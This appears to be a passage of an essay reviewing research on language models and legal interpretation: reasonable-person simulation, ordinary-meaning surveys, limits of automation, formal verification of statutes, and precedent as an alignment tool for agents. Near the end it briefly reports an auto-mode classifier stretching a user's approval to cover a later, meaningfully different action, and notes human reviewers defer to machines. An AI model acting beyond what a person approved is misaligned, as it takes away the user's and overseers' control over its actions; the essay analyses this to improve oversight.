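A model that departs from the literal text of a rule needs some idea of what people would find reasonable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether models have one by repeating three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. It used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, each from a fresh session so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

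The models reproduced some results that you would not predict from a law textbook. For example, when judging whether someone had been careless, both the models and the human participants gave more weight to what other people usually do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others.

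This weakness matters most in borderline cases. Suppose 45% of people would call a mobility scooter a vehicle, and a model estimates 60%. The estimate correctly shows that the scooter is a doubtful case, but anyone who uses it to decide what most people would say will get the wrong answer.

Some American judges already consult models about the meaning of words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked several models whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer didn't decide the case, but he recommended models as one tool among several. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes a survey that asked 2,800 people whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other things are vehicles. Models' estimates correlated significantly with people's answers.

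Pruss and Allen are willing to assume that models could predict such surveys accurately. They object that deciding how a legal word applies is partly a question of what the law ought to do, and nobody elected the survey's participants to answer it. The ambulance example supports their objection. Nearly everyone would agree that an ambulance is a vehicle, so following an accurate prediction of the survey would keep it out of the park.

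One better question to ask the model is whether people think the ambulance should be let in, though whoever words the question would still have some influence over the answer. In experiments by Struchiner and colleagues, people's verdicts on rule-breaking shifted when they were also asked about blame. A model trained on what people write would presumably inherit some of that instability.

Still, a private company that runs an agent doesn't need a democratic mandate to decide what "delete" means. A decent prediction of what most users would expect is useful for that decision, especially if it shows when opinions are divided and the agent should ask.

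### Work that AI supposedly can't take over

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that some work done entirely on computers will resist automation however good models become. "Metis" is a Greek word for practical knowledge gained through experience. Li lists five marks of such work. One is normative open texture, which means that the task involves norms too vague or contested to determine how they apply. The other four are irreversible consequences, reliance on human relationships, opponents who adapt, and the need for a particular person to answer for the outcome.

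One of Li's examples is a post shared two million times in four hours during a disputed election. It uses an ambiguous metaphor in a regional dialect, and a classifier is 73% confident that it incites violence. Li thinks more data would not help, because the difficulty is that the facts have conflicting interpretations. In another example, a bank must comply with a new law against "unjustified disparate impact" that doesn't define "unjustified".

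The claim about open texture looks weak as a prediction about performance. "Most significant relationship" is about as open as legal phrases get, and GPT-5 applied it with reasons that Posner and Saran found clear and accurate. Language models already do much of Meta's reviewing. People who disagree about incitement will disagree with a model's verdict, as they would with a human moderator's.

Li has a stronger case on responsibility. If the classifier removes the post and the election turns violent, somebody has to explain the decision and be able to lose their job over it. That need won't disappear when models improve. This is a reason people should keep certain decisions, but it doesn't show that AI can't make them well.

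Li also doubts that having a person approve each of a model's recommendations helps, since people tend to defer to the machine. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human testers supports this. Li would instead have people lead while AI assists. That may suit an oncologist planning one patient's treatment, but an agent that takes thousands of small steps a day can't wait for a person to lead each one. At most, a person can lead the few steps that show several of Li's marks together, such as publishing a statement or firing a supplier.

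### Proving the parts that can be proved

Heydari and Leowald (2026) are much more optimistic in *Closing the Loop*. They propose that a language model translate laws into a formal language, and that a small, separate program check the translation for gaps and contradictions. The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes in which a general rule applies unless one of its exceptions does. The program reports a conflict if two exceptions apply at once, and a gap if no rule or exception applies.

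Computation can settle some legal questions. Under German law, a one-month period that starts from an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day falls on a weekend or holiday. A computer can work this out and prove, for every possible date, that the deadline never falls before the event that triggered it. These easy cases are worth getting right because missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims in the figures that Heydari and Leowald cite.

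A program that checks a language model's reasoning can guarantee less when the question is open-textured. American courts, for example, consider five factors when they decide whether an activity affects commerce between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The program would check that the analysis covers all five in a valid order, but the language model would still judge whether the activity is "economic in nature".

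A check that every required question has an answer would probably have caught the bankruptcy questionnaires that stopped too early. A formal version of France's family benefits law has exposed an error in the software that calculates the payments.

But a proof covers only the formal text, so a verified translation of the Revenue Act would have certified Mrs Gregory's exemption. The translation may also be wrong. Heydari and Leowald cite a test in which GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala code that was grammatically valid 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still encode the wrong rule. They say they have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems.

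A rule check on an agent could borrow the conflict and gap reports without the rest of the system. Most checks apply a default answer to actions that no rule covers, without reporting that they did so. A check that reported "no rule applies" would at least show its author where a new rule is needed. It couldn't report that the word "vehicle" had matched something nobody had in mind, because the program can't distinguish that from an ordinary match.

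### Filling in a rule with decided cases

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) describes how each court decision about a doubtful case becomes a precedent that later judges can use to place new cases, so they don't start from the bare words of the rule each time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies this idea to AI. If a developer only tells a model to be fair, the model interprets the word based on its training data, and nobody knows in advance what it will do. Adding a set of decisions that people accept as fair gives the model something more specific to follow.

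A team at the University of Washington has tried to build such a collection. They took legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts how an AI should respond and which facts would change their answers. A language model then wrote variations on each question, for example by changing a person's age if the experts had said age mattered. Members of the public judged responses to the new cases. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used the collection to train a model.

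Heydari and Leowald use the example of a rule against vehicles in a park to explain how precedent narrows a term, drawing on work by the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, and that this outweighs the fact that people ride mopeds for fun. An equally fast motorised scooter must then count as a vehicle too, while a child's tricycle cannot, because it is slow. The precedent doesn't settle whether an ambulance counts, because that case involves a reason the court never weighed. The next decision will set another precedent.

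They infer that open texture shrinks as decisions accumulate. This is plausible for cases that resemble old ones, but new inventions keep appearing, and precedents can turn out to be wrong. In one of their own examples, an appeals court treated it as settled that a dredge was not a "vessel", because an earlier court had decided that a similar platform was not one. The Supreme Court then held that the dredge was a vessel.

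Some evidence suggests that models would use precedents well. GPT-4o followed them closely in the war crimes appeal. The documents in the car accident case included two South Dakota decisions that had applied the law of the shared home state, and GPT-5 followed them every time. But the side that wanted the other state's law had argued that those decisions were different from this case, and some of the human judges seem to have agreed. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would recognise when such an argument should win.

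Agents risk following a precedent too far. Auto mode's classifier in effect did this when it stretched a user's approval to cover a later action that was similar but different in a way that mattered. A useful record would therefore need the reason for each decision, as in the moped case. For example, it would say "Yes, force-push this branch, because nobody else is using it" rather than just "yes". It would also need some examples of similar actions that the reason doesn't cover.

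Caputo suggests that a language model could collect those examples by generating cases and asking people which ones fit a principle, but he notes that models tend to produce typical cases, and a developer needs the doubtful ones. Actual work is a better source. Each time an agent stops to ask whether it may delete something, the developer could record the answer, and after a few months the record would cover most of the common doubts. Another user may want something different, so one person's answer shouldn't bind everyone.

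Somebody also has to be able to overrule precedents in the record. The mistake about the dredge came to light because the losing side appealed. An agent that follows a bad precedent doesn't ask anyone, so no one would review the cases in which the precedent did harm. Whoever keeps the record would have to look for those cases by checking a sample of the actions that the model allowed without raising a question.
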